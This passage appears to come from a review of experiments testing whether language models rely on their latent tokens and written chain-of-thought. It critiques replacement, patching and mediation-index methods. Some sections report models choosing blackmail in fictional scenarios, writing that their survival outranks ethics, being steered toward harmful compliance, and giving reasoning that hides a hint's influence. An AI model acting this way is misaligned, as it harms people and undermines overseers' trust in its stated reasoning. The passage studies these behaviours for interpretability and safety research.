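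The noise had the same mean and standard deviation as the original tokens. If Li and colleagues matched these statistics separately for each coordinate, the noise stayed in the narrow region the tokens occupied. If they matched them once across all coordinates, the noise probably moved the tokens much further.

Setting the latent tokens to values close to zero more than halved the stage 2 model's accuracy, so the model's output does depend on the contents of those tokens. But the drop in accuracy looks like damage, because the model began to repeat itself.

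For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a model that describes the imagined image in words. When another model rewrote these descriptions, accuracy on V\* fell from 85.9 to 22.5 percent. The two interventions are not equivalent, though, because the rewritten descriptions supported a wrong answer, while the shared vector did not favour any answer.

The collapse may be the more important finding. Tokens that barely vary with the image cannot transmit much of the image's effect on the output, however strongly the model depends on them. Similarly, the mediator in the earlier network with m = 2 and y = x + 3m had no indirect effect, although the output depended on it. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to current models and do not reject latent reasoning in general.

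### Replacements that move the tokens further

Viveiros and colleagues tested released versions of LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn by replacing their latent tokens with zeros, random noise or oracle tokens from a region of an unrelated image, and by removing them. Most of these changes are large. LVR's tokens had a similarity of 0.43 to 0.50 with the oracle tokens they were meant to match, and were hardly closer to those than to other questions' oracle tokens. At a similarity of 0.5, two vectors of equal length are as far apart as they are long. Replacing LVR's tokens with oracle tokens from an unrelated region therefore moved them by roughly their own length, about twice the usual distance between its tokens for two different questions.

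On V\* and on BLINK, a test of visual perception, every model had at least one replacement that kept accuracy within two percentage points of normal. Viveiros and colleagues also tested the models on VisCoT, a dataset on which three of the four designs were trained. They counted a model as relying on its tokens only if it did significantly better with them than with every replacement. None of the 18 combinations of model version and test met this standard.

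The standard suits the question of whether a model needs its tokens, because one uninformative replacement that preserves accuracy shows that the model can manage without their content. It is too lenient for showing that the tokens have no effect. On VisCoT, ILVR's accuracy fell by 2.9 points when its tokens were replaced with zeros and by 2.2 when they were removed, both clearly more than chance. But accuracy rose by 1.3 points when they were replaced with tokens from an unrelated region, so ILVR did not count as relying on its tokens.

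The smaller tests could also have missed moderate effects. If one answer in ten switches between right and wrong, the minimum detectable effect is about 6 percentage points on V\* (191 questions), 5 on BLINK (265) and 1.6 on VisCoT (3,000).

On GQA, a test of questions that require several steps, ILVR scored 83.9 percent under every condition. This null effect is almost no evidence about whether ILVR ignores its latent tokens, because it produced them for only 1.1 percent of the questions and there was nothing to replace on the rest.

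The models' own tokens might also have been too poor to help. When Viveiros and colleagues supplied the correct oracle tokens on VisCoT, accuracy rose by 0 to 4 points. LVR gained the most, from 73 to 77 percent, but it scored 78 percent with no latent tokens. Even good tokens made little difference. This is a much stronger result than a null effect from replacing collapsed tokens.

### Training a model to need its tokens

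Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the models had never needed their latent tokens, because a crop adds no information to an image the models can already see. To check, they retrained LanteRn with uninformative placeholders instead of oracle tokens, and it reached the same accuracy, 79 percent.

They then changed the training data so that the tokens would be useful. In one version, they masked the relevant region of the image, so that only the oracle tokens contained it. In another, they trained LanteRn on puzzles with Tetris-like shapes. Each puzzle shows a shape and a rotated copy of it, and the model has to choose which of four options shows a second shape rotated the same way. The oracle tokens encode a picture of the rotated second shape.

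| Tokens supplied | Ordinary images | Masked images | Rotation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct oracle tokens | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| Oracle tokens from another example | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| Placeholders throughout training | 79% | 59% | 34% |

These experiments serve as positive controls. The replacements that made no difference with ordinary images lowered accuracy by 14 to 16 points with masked images and by 56 to 61 points on the rotation puzzles, where guessing gives 25 percent. So the replacements can change the model's answers, and a model of this design can learn to depend on its latent tokens. But the controls cover only LanteRn, and detecting effects this large doesn't show that the test would detect an effect of one or two points.

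Models can also use latent tokens that are very similar across inputs. In the rotation puzzles, the oracle tokens for different puzzles had an average similarity of 0.90, yet giving the model the tokens for the wrong puzzle lowered accuracy from 86 to 30 percent.

The model depends heavily on its latent tokens but cannot produce useful ones for these puzzles. When it had to produce its own, it scored only 33 percent, and the tokens were nearly the same for every puzzle, with an average similarity of 0.98. Replacing them with tokens from another puzzle never lowered accuracy below 30 percent, so a researcher without access to the oracle tokens might have concluded that the model ignores its tokens.

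### Unchanged accuracy can hide changed answers

Because opposite effects can cancel in an average, accuracy can stay the same although many single answers change.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) observed something like this in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* They trained four language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to use five Coconut-style latent tokens. They then swapped the tokens between questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

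| Model | Accuracy with own tokens | Accuracy with swapped tokens | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.7% | 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3% | 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4% | 71.0% | 23.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent tokens are placeholders with very limited influence. Swapping them changed far fewer answers than swapping written reasoning, which changed 53 to 75 percent. But if the models ignored the latent tokens, swapping them would not have changed any answers, unless the models chose their words partly at random. Running the same questions twice without a swap would show how many of the changes are due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also found that the latent tokens clustered together, so a swap may have changed them only a little.

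In a second experiment, they tried to steer the models into complying with harmful requests. They trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, then made the smallest edit to a token that would make the probe classify it as safe. Edits to the latent tokens succeeded in 0 to 10 percent of cases. Edits to the written reasoning succeeded in 50 to 58 percent of cases in the two Llama models, but in only about 12 percent in Qwen and Falcon.

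This null effect is weak evidence that models ignore their latent reasoning tokens, because the method makes only the smallest edit to the mediator that changes the probe's classification. That edit may not affect anything that later layers use. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, since a written argument usually has many more than five tokens to edit. In Qwen, the difference almost disappears, at 9.6 against 11.9 percent.

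### Removing the tokens from graph search and arithmetic

Whether a model needs its latent tokens also depends on the task. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 small on graph search, in which the model follows a chain of logical relations to a target, and on arithmetic word problems. They then tested the models with all latent tokens removed.

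| Model | Graph search: with tokens | Without | Arithmetic: with tokens | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages partly shuffled in training | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed placeholders | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On graph search, removing Coconut's latent reasoning tokens changed whether its answer was correct on only one of 500 questions. This count is much more informative than an unchanged average, in which gains and losses could cancel. On arithmetic, removal changed 391 of Coconut's 1,319 answers from right to wrong and 21 from wrong to right.

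The drop on arithmetic doesn't prove that the content of the tokens matters, because removing them also takes away several steps of computation and a format the model was trained on. The model in the last row receives the same learned vectors on every question, so its tokens have no question-specific content when they enter the network. Removing them still lowered the score by 5 points in GPT-2, and by 23 points when Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B.

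They tested the content separately by running Coconut on a different question and restoring its activations from the original one. On arithmetic, restoring the activations at all six latent positions removed about 69 percent of the difference between the two output distributions, so the content seems to matter for arithmetic in this model. On graph search, it removed only about 7 percent, while restoring the activations at the question's positions removed about 90 percent. In the Llama version of Coconut, restoring the latent activations on arithmetic removed only about 20 percent, although removing the tokens lowered accuracy by 21 points.

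A related control weakens an earlier argument that Coconut's tokens perform a search. When researchers decode these tokens on graph problems, probability shifts step by step towards the nodes that lead to the target, which looks like a search through several routes at once. The model with fixed placeholders shows the same pattern, even though it never feeds its own vectors back in as input.

### The case for graded influence

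Aswal and colleagues object to dividing latent tokens into those a model uses and those it bypasses. When a researcher removes the tokens, other parts of the network may produce the answer instead, as backup heads do, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the tokens were inactive when present. Aswal and colleagues propose measuring how strongly the tokens influence the output, and along which directions.

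To find the sensitive directions, they calculated how the model's error would change with small changes to each latent token. In Coconut on graph search, about 12 of the 768 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of this sensitivity. They then multiplied the token's component within these dimensions by a factor α and left the rest unchanged:

new token = h + (α − 1) · (component of h in the sensitive dimensions)

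Setting α to 0 removes the component and did not change whether any answer was correct. This says very little by itself, because the component made up only 2.6 percent of the token's length. Larger factors did change answers:

| Factor α | Size of the edit, relative to the token | Answers changed | Answers changed, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 25 | 0.62 | 2.4% | 0.3% |
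| 50 | 1.27 | 17.2% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2.57 | 34.4% | 1.2% |

The control makes the effect convincing because it shows that the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Twelve random dimensions out of 768 contain about 12 percent of a vector's length on average, so the random edits were nearly five times as large as the ones in the table, yet they changed almost nothing.

However, hardly any answers changed until α reached 25, and most of the effect came at 50 and 100, when the edit was larger than the token itself. Tokens altered this much probably never occur in ordinary use. The experiment shows that latent tokens can influence the answer, but it isn't good evidence that they do so when the model runs normally. In the Llama version with fixed placeholders, answers changed only at a factor of 100, and Aswal and colleagues suspect unnatural activations were the cause.

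On arithmetic, removing the sensitive component was more informative than amplifying it. The component made up 37 percent of the length of Coconut's tokens, and removing it lowered accuracy from 35.7 to 9.2 percent, almost as much as removing the tokens altogether. Removing the same number of random dimensions, which would contain about 41 percent of the length, lowered accuracy only to 34.6 percent. Doubling the sensitive component changed 25.6 percent of answers, compared with 20.4 percent for random dimensions, but at factors of 5 and above, amplifying random dimensions changed about as many answers as amplifying the sensitive component, or more.

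A small edit to one latent token can also change more answers than removing all of them, if it points in the right direction. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied Coconut and CODI in models of three to eight billion parameters. Removing all latent tokens changed 10.7 percent of answers. Rotating a single early token towards a vector associated with the answer changed 21.5 percent, and moving it in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1 percent. Neither edit changed the length of the token's vector much. In related experiments on accuracy, the best step of the second kind was only 20 percent of that length.

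Removing a token can therefore have less effect than making a much smaller change to it. Removal takes away whatever the token contributes, whereas a targeted edit adds a signal favouring a particular answer, and the model's own token may never contain such a signal.

Chang and colleagues also transplanted whole sequences of latent tokens from one question to another. This changed only 2.5 percent of answers, compared with 95 percent when they transplanted written reasoning, yet they interpret the result as the transfer of a reasoning plan. If the latent tokens of different questions were as similar as those in the visual models, the transplant may have changed them very little.

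### Not needed, not used and not usable

The statement that a model ignores its latent tokens can mean three things:

- The tokens are **not needed** if the model performs as well without them.
- The tokens are **not used** if the answers do not depend on the values they take when the model runs normally.
- The tokens are **not usable** if no value written into them could change the answer.

Removing the latent reasoning tokens tests the first claim. Testing the second requires replacing their values with values they take on other inputs, and comparing individual answers as well as averages. The third claim covers every possible value of the tokens, so no finite set of replacements can establish it without further knowledge of the network.

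A model may use latent tokens that it doesn't need, as LVR does. Removing LVR's latent tokens raised its accuracy from 73 to 78 percent on VisCoT and from 78.1 to 83.7 percent on GQA, so the tokens evidently affect its answers for the worse. Viveiros and colleagues could not have detected this with their significance test, which checked only whether normal accuracy was higher than accuracy under the replacements.

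Conversely, removing latent tokens can make a model appear to reason with them when it may not. Before its final stage of reinforcement learning, Monet scored 70.2 percent on GQA with its own tokens, 69.8 percent with tokens from an unrelated image, and 33.1 percent with none. Its accuracy depended on having plausible vectors in those positions, but not on which image they came from. After reinforcement learning, Monet scored about 75 percent with or without the tokens.

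The version of Coconut with partly shuffled training stages seems to be a milder case. Removing its latent tokens lowered its graph search score by 4.2 points, but stable differences between questions made up only 0.4 percent of the variance in those tokens, while differences between steps made up 99.1 percent. The drop therefore probably comes from losing the extra steps or the expected format, although the small differences between questions might still matter.

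Claims that the tokens are unusable have the least support. Tokens close to zero disrupted Mirage, and targeted edits changed about a fifth to a quarter of the answers in Chang and colleagues' experiments. The best evidence for such a claim comes from CODI on graph search. Multiplying the component of its tokens in the most sensitive dimensions by 100, a change of about ten times the tokens' length, altered 1.2 percent of answers, compared with 0.9 percent for random dimensions. Even there, another direction might have had more effect, or the transformation that CODI applies to each token before feeding it back might have reduced the change.

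## Do models ignore their written reasoning?

Written reasoning is easier to test than latent tokens, because a researcher can read it, change its meaning and work out which answer the changed version implies. If the model's answer then stays the same, the model may be ignoring its written reasoning, but it's also possible that the change was not a reason for a different answer.

### The chain of thought as a mediator

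The question is the treatment x, the chain of thought is the mediator c, and the answer is the outcome Y(x, c). The model can still read the question when it answers, so the question has a direct path to the answer as well as one through the chain of thought. To intervene, a researcher replaces some or all of the chain of thought, then either asks for the answer immediately or lets the model continue reasoning first.

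Suppose a model is asked how many pens there are in three boxes of four plus two loose ones, and it writes "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 + 2 = 14". Rewording this as "three boxes of four make twelve, and two more make fourteen" doesn't change the answer it implies. The model will still answer 14 whether it uses its written reasoning or ignores it, so this test can't show which it does. Changing the first result to 15 and deleting everything after it is a better test, because the remaining text now implies 17. But if the model still answers 14, it may have ignored the text, or it may have read the step and corrected it.

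Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried several such edits in 2023. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model write the remaining steps, reworded the opening, or replaced the whole text with dots. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* repeats these tests on Llama-3.1-8B with logic questions and measures the change in the answer's score on a scale from −1 to 1. The average change was 0.65 for cutting the reasoning short, 0.65 for dots and 0.40 for mistakes, but only −0.04 for rewording. A test that used only rewording would have found almost no effect in a model that depends heavily on its reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short alters the text far more, but it also removes steps of computation and a format the model expects, as removing latent tokens does.

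### Edits with a known new answer

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, used tasks in which a fixed rule turns the model's written work into an answer, so that every edit implies one correct new answer. They tested 12 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters on four benchmarks:

- In RiceChem, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number of true items.
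- In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and these determine whether the claim is supported.
- In TabFact, it writes a query that checks a statement against a table.
- In CRUXEval, it traces a short Python program line by line, then gives the output.

In one CRUXEval example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the model writes the trace y = 4 and answers 8. Somov and colleagues changed the trace to y = 7, placed it at the start of the model's reply and asked only for the final answer. The model should answer 14 if it works from the trace and 8 if it works from the program. If the original trace or checklist was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one instead.

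They then measured how often the answer matched the written work before the edit, after the edit, and both times. The gap is the share of cases that matched before the edit but not after it. These are averages over the 12 models:

| Benchmark | Matched before | Matched after | Matched both times | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% | 18 |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% | 24 |
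| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% | 7 |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% | 24 |

Somov and colleagues put the gap at about 18 to 23 points on three of the benchmarks, slightly less than in the model-by-model results. They conclude that models do not reliably base their answers on the written work, but add that the results "do not imply that intermediate structures are ignored". The third column supports that caveat. The models' answers matched the replaced text in 30 to 58 percent of cases, and such matches would be rare if the models ignored edits designed to change the answer.

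The gap is also an imperfect measure of how much a model ignores its checklist. A case counts as matching both times only if it passes two checks, so mistakes create a gap too. Suppose a model always works from its checklist but miscounts the true items 20 percent of the time, independently before and after the edit. It matches in 80 percent of cases before the edit, and in 64 percent both before and after. The resulting 16-point gap is almost as large as the average on RiceChem, although the model never ignored the checklist.

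The CRUXEval results are harder to explain as careless mistakes. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave answers that matched its own trace in 74 percent of cases but the replacement trace in only 17 percent. Somov and colleagues suggest that models good at reading code calculate the output directly from the program. On RiceChem, where the grade requires adding up the checklist, the same model's answers matched 83 percent of the time before and after the replacement.

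Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. But the researchers could correct only work that the model had got wrong, so the corrections probably involved harder questions. Following an introduced error is also stronger evidence that a model uses its written reasoning, because the model is unlikely to reach the resulting wrong answer without using the edited text. After a correction, it might reach the right answer from the question alone.

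### Letting a tool calculate the answer

Somov and colleagues gave eight models a tool that applies the rule, to separate miscounting from ignoring the written reasoning. Each model passed its checklist, query or trace to the tool, and the tool's result counted as the answer. The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and benchmark. The exceptions included two small models on RiceChem, Gemma-2 2B (26 points) and Falcon-3 3B (18 points), which had trouble writing the tool call correctly.

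Somov and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule. But the tool also blocks the direct path, because the question can now affect the answer only through what the model passes to the tool. The gap would therefore shrink whether the models had been miscounting or ignoring their written work. Somov and colleagues themselves attribute the gap to ignored written work for the larger Qwen models on CRUXEval.

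With the tool, average accuracy fell from 49 to 28 percent on TabFact and from 40 to 30 percent on CRUXEval. Faulty tool calls may explain part of this drop, but it also suggests that, without the tool, models often gave correct answers that their written work did not imply.

Telling the models to trust the written work had mixed effects. The strongest instructions raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B matched both times from 52 to 63 percent on RiceChem, but lowered it from 31 to 21 percent on AVeriTeC. Training the same model to prefer answers that follow the edited text raised the share to 73 percent on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, this training raised accuracy from 63 to 92 percent but left this share at 29 percent, so a model can improve at a task without depending more on its written work.

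### Implausible edits and steps that return

An edit may also have little effect because the model would never have written it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave models fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone, inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning, and let the model continue. Sentences the researchers wrote by hand or took from other chains of thought changed the rate of blackmail very little. They then had the model write many possible next sentences and selected those with the intended meaning. The selected sentences had much larger effects, and some types stopped blackmail altogether.

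An unnatural handwritten sentence is like an out-of-distribution activation, except that it tends to hide an effect instead of creating one. The model often ignored the sentence or soon contradicted it. The edits in *Breaking the Chain* worked more often, perhaps because the model had to answer immediately and had no chance to recover.

Models can also write a deleted step again later, much as backup heads replace a missing head. Macar and colleagues therefore deleted a sentence repeatedly until nothing similar appeared in the rest of the reasoning. Statements about self-preservation, such as one putting the model's survival above ethics, disappeared after about one to four deletions. Removing them barely changed what the model did. The KL divergence between the outcome distributions with and without them was about 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means the distributions are identical.

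This null effect is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers checked that the content was gone, and removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect under the same procedure. It applies to what the models wrote about self-preservation, but a tendency towards it could still affect their behaviour without appearing in the text.

### A hint that the reasoning never mentions

Another common test adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, researchers often call its reasoning unfaithful. But the hint may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer.

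Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated these routes by measuring the hint's direct and indirect effects on the probability of the hinted answer. For the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. For the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning the model had written after reading the hint, without mentioning it.

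The experiments used three models with three to eight billion parameters and three sets of multiple-choice questions. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was clearly different from zero for every model and dataset. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two datasets and smaller for Gemma-3-4B on two datasets. The reasoning also made the other answers less likely.

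When metadata stated the answer outright, the hint's direct effect was usually larger than its indirect effect through the written reasoning. The indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the correct option in the worked examples and the suggested option in the question. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama also showed indirect effects. In Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect because the reasoning written under it made the hinted answer less likely.

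These results show that reasoning can transmit a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. However, an automated judge decided which texts mentioned the hint, and it missed about two thirds of the mentions in a comparison with human labels. The reasoning also sometimes states the model's answer, so part of the indirect effect may come from the model copying that answer.

An experiment by Macar and colleagues helps with the second problem. They took 40 questions on which a professor's hint had made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model more likely to give a wrong answer, and chose one chain of thought for each that never mentioned the hint. They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, whereas it would have jumped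 at one sentence if the model were only copying a final conclusion. The hint also changed how the model reasoned. With the hint, the model used the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, 30 percent less.

### Counting only switches to the predicted answer

An answer can change because the model used the new content or because the intervention damaged its processing. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) therefore counted only switches to one predicted answer. Their questions required two to six steps of looking up facts about invented words. For each step, they changed one fact in the prompt so that the step gave a different word, and recorded the activations where the model wrote that word. They then patched these activations into the original run at the same step.

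| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Switched to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patching the written step, layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patching the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patching the fact in the prompt (positive control) | 83% |
| Editing the text of the step | 88.2% |
| Patching after the answer | 0% |

The written steps matter here, since damage alone would rarely produce the predicted word. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68.4 percent on questions with two steps to 29.7 percent on those with six.

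Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model uses its steps, but patching may also understate it. Patching at layer 8 leaves earlier layers unchanged, and it covers only part of a word when the old and new words have different numbers of tokens. Even the positive control worked less often than text editing, so the two methods may differ partly because patching is a less complete intervention.

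The effect of patching a reasoning step disappeared by layer 20 of 36. By then, the model had already moved the relevant information from the step to the positions of later words, so a researcher who patched only the upper layers would have found no effect, even for steps that determined most of the answers.

### The effect of task difficulty

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error into one step of a model's written reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly. The error led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on GSM8K (school mathematics), 22.3 percent on MMLU (general knowledge) and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Its ordinary accuracy on these tests was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 percent, respectively.

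The edits differed between tests, because only the mathematics questions had received changes to numbers. Jia and Mu therefore tried both types of edit on GSM8K and on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard:

| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

They also varied the size of the numerical errors. Adding 1 to a number, doubling it, or doubling it and adding 3 changed the rate by at most 4 points on either task, while the difference between the tasks stayed above 60 points. The null effects on easy mathematics are therefore unlikely to be due to errors that were too small. The model can apparently solve easy problems again using only the question, whereas in long calculations it depends on the numbers it has written.

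If the answer stays the same despite the error, the tested model may have ignored its written reasoning, or it may have noticed the error and rejected it. In these experiments, a second language model classified between 4 and 89 percent of unchanged answers as silently ignoring the error, depending on its instructions. Human annotators agreed most with the classifications made under the instructions that gave 89 percent. Most unchanged answers therefore involved no written correction, but the tested model could have rejected the error without saying so in writing.

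The human checks also lowered the figure for BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, people found that the error had led to a wrong answer in 24 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent by the study's own labels. The human figures were 15 percent for MMLU and 0 percent for GSM8K, so the order of the tests stayed the same.

### Removing features that reasoning shares with direct answers

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* looks for the link inside the network. The researchers ran five models on each question with and without written reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features active in both runs just as the model gave its answer. Removing these shared features from the run without reasoning lowered the answer's probability by about 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the model and dataset.

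As a control, removing the same number of features active only in the run without reasoning lowered the probability by 0.02 to 0.17 on average. The researchers describe this as close to zero, but in some cases it is a large share of the effect of removing the shared features. For Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, removing the control features lowered the probability by 0.14, and removing the shared features lowered it by 0.32. Removing the same number of the most active features had about the same effect as removing the shared ones, so the shared features may matter because they are strongly active.

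The controls make it unlikely that the size of the edit explains the whole effect. But the experiment doesn't test whether the written text affects the answer. The main intervention is in a run with no written reasoning. A second version is in the run with reasoning, but it too changes activations only where the model answers. Both interventions show that the answer depends on features that are active with or without the written reasoning, and the question alone might have activated those features.

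### How an index can turn a null effect into "bypass"

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, propose a score called the CoT Mediation Index. They run a model on a prompt with reasoning and on one without it. At one layer, they replace the activations at the reasoning's positions with those from the other run, and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Call this drop A. They do the same at random positions outside the reasoning and call the average drop B. If the log-probability rises, they record a drop of zero. The index is then:

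- 0, if A + B is below 0.0001
- max(0, A − B) / max(A + B, 0.001), otherwise

They define "bypass" as 1 minus the index. The two floors, 0.0001 and 0.001, have a sensible purpose, because a ratio of two tiny numbers is mostly noise. For example, without either floor, drops of 0.00004 and 0.00001 would give an index of 0.6. But when A + B is below 0.0001, the formula sets the index to 0 instead of leaving it blank, which makes the bypass 1. A test that detected nothing therefore gets the same score as one that showed complete independence from the reasoning.

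Some invented cases show how the formula behaves:

| Result of patching | A | B | Index | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither patch has a noticeable effect | 0.00004 | 0.00001 | 0 | 1 |
| The reasoning patch raises the log-probability by 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both patches do equal damage | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The reasoning patch does more damage | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the reasoning patch has an effect, and it is tiny | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

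In the second case, patching the reasoning makes the answer more than seven times as likely, a large effect in the unexpected direction. In the last case, patching makes the answer only 0.1 percent less likely, but the index still indicates complete mediation. The index compares A with B and gives little information about the size of either.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues scored a true and a false answer to each of ten questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The index was exactly 0 for 17 of the 20 answers and at most 0.0092 for the rest, which they describe as near-total bypass. But the only reasoning text in the prompt "with reasoning" was the sentence "Let's think step by step", so there was no argument for the model to bypass.

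In their other experiments, the reasoning came from the datasets, not from the model. On StrategyQA, where the prompts included supporting facts, Qwen3-4B had an average index of 0 in all 36 layers. In the lookup experiment by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, patching one of Qwen3-4B's own written steps usually switched its answer to the predicted one. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but the index of 0 can't describe how Qwen3-4B treats written reasoning in general.

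Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low index in a late layer does not necessarily mean the model bypassed its written reasoning, because it may already have moved the information to other positions. The patch may also be incomplete, because the prompt without reasoning is shorter and has few matching positions from which to copy activations into a long passage of reasoning.

An "undetermined" category would avoid treating failed tests as evidence. An index of 0 would count as bypass only if the reasoning changed the answer's probability in the first place, the patch changed the activations by an ordinary amount, and a patch known to matter had a detectable effect at the same layer. Otherwise the result would be undetermined.

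Suppose 5 of 20 prompts have an index of 0.6, 3 have an index of 0 and pass these checks, and 12 have an index of 0 and fail them. The original method averages all 20, which gives an index of 0.15 and a bypass of 0.85. Averaging only the 8 informative prompts gives an index of 0.375 and a bypass of 0.625. The other 60 percent of the prompts are undetermined.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) apply a similar rule to edited text. They start a model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer. If the argument agrees with the conclusion the model reached by itself, an unchanged answer is ambiguous, so they exclude the case and report what share of cases remains. Across 12 models, they classified 49.7 percent of outputs as unfaithful. Most of these failed because the reasoning and the answer supported different conclusions without explanation, not because the inserted argument had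 no influence.
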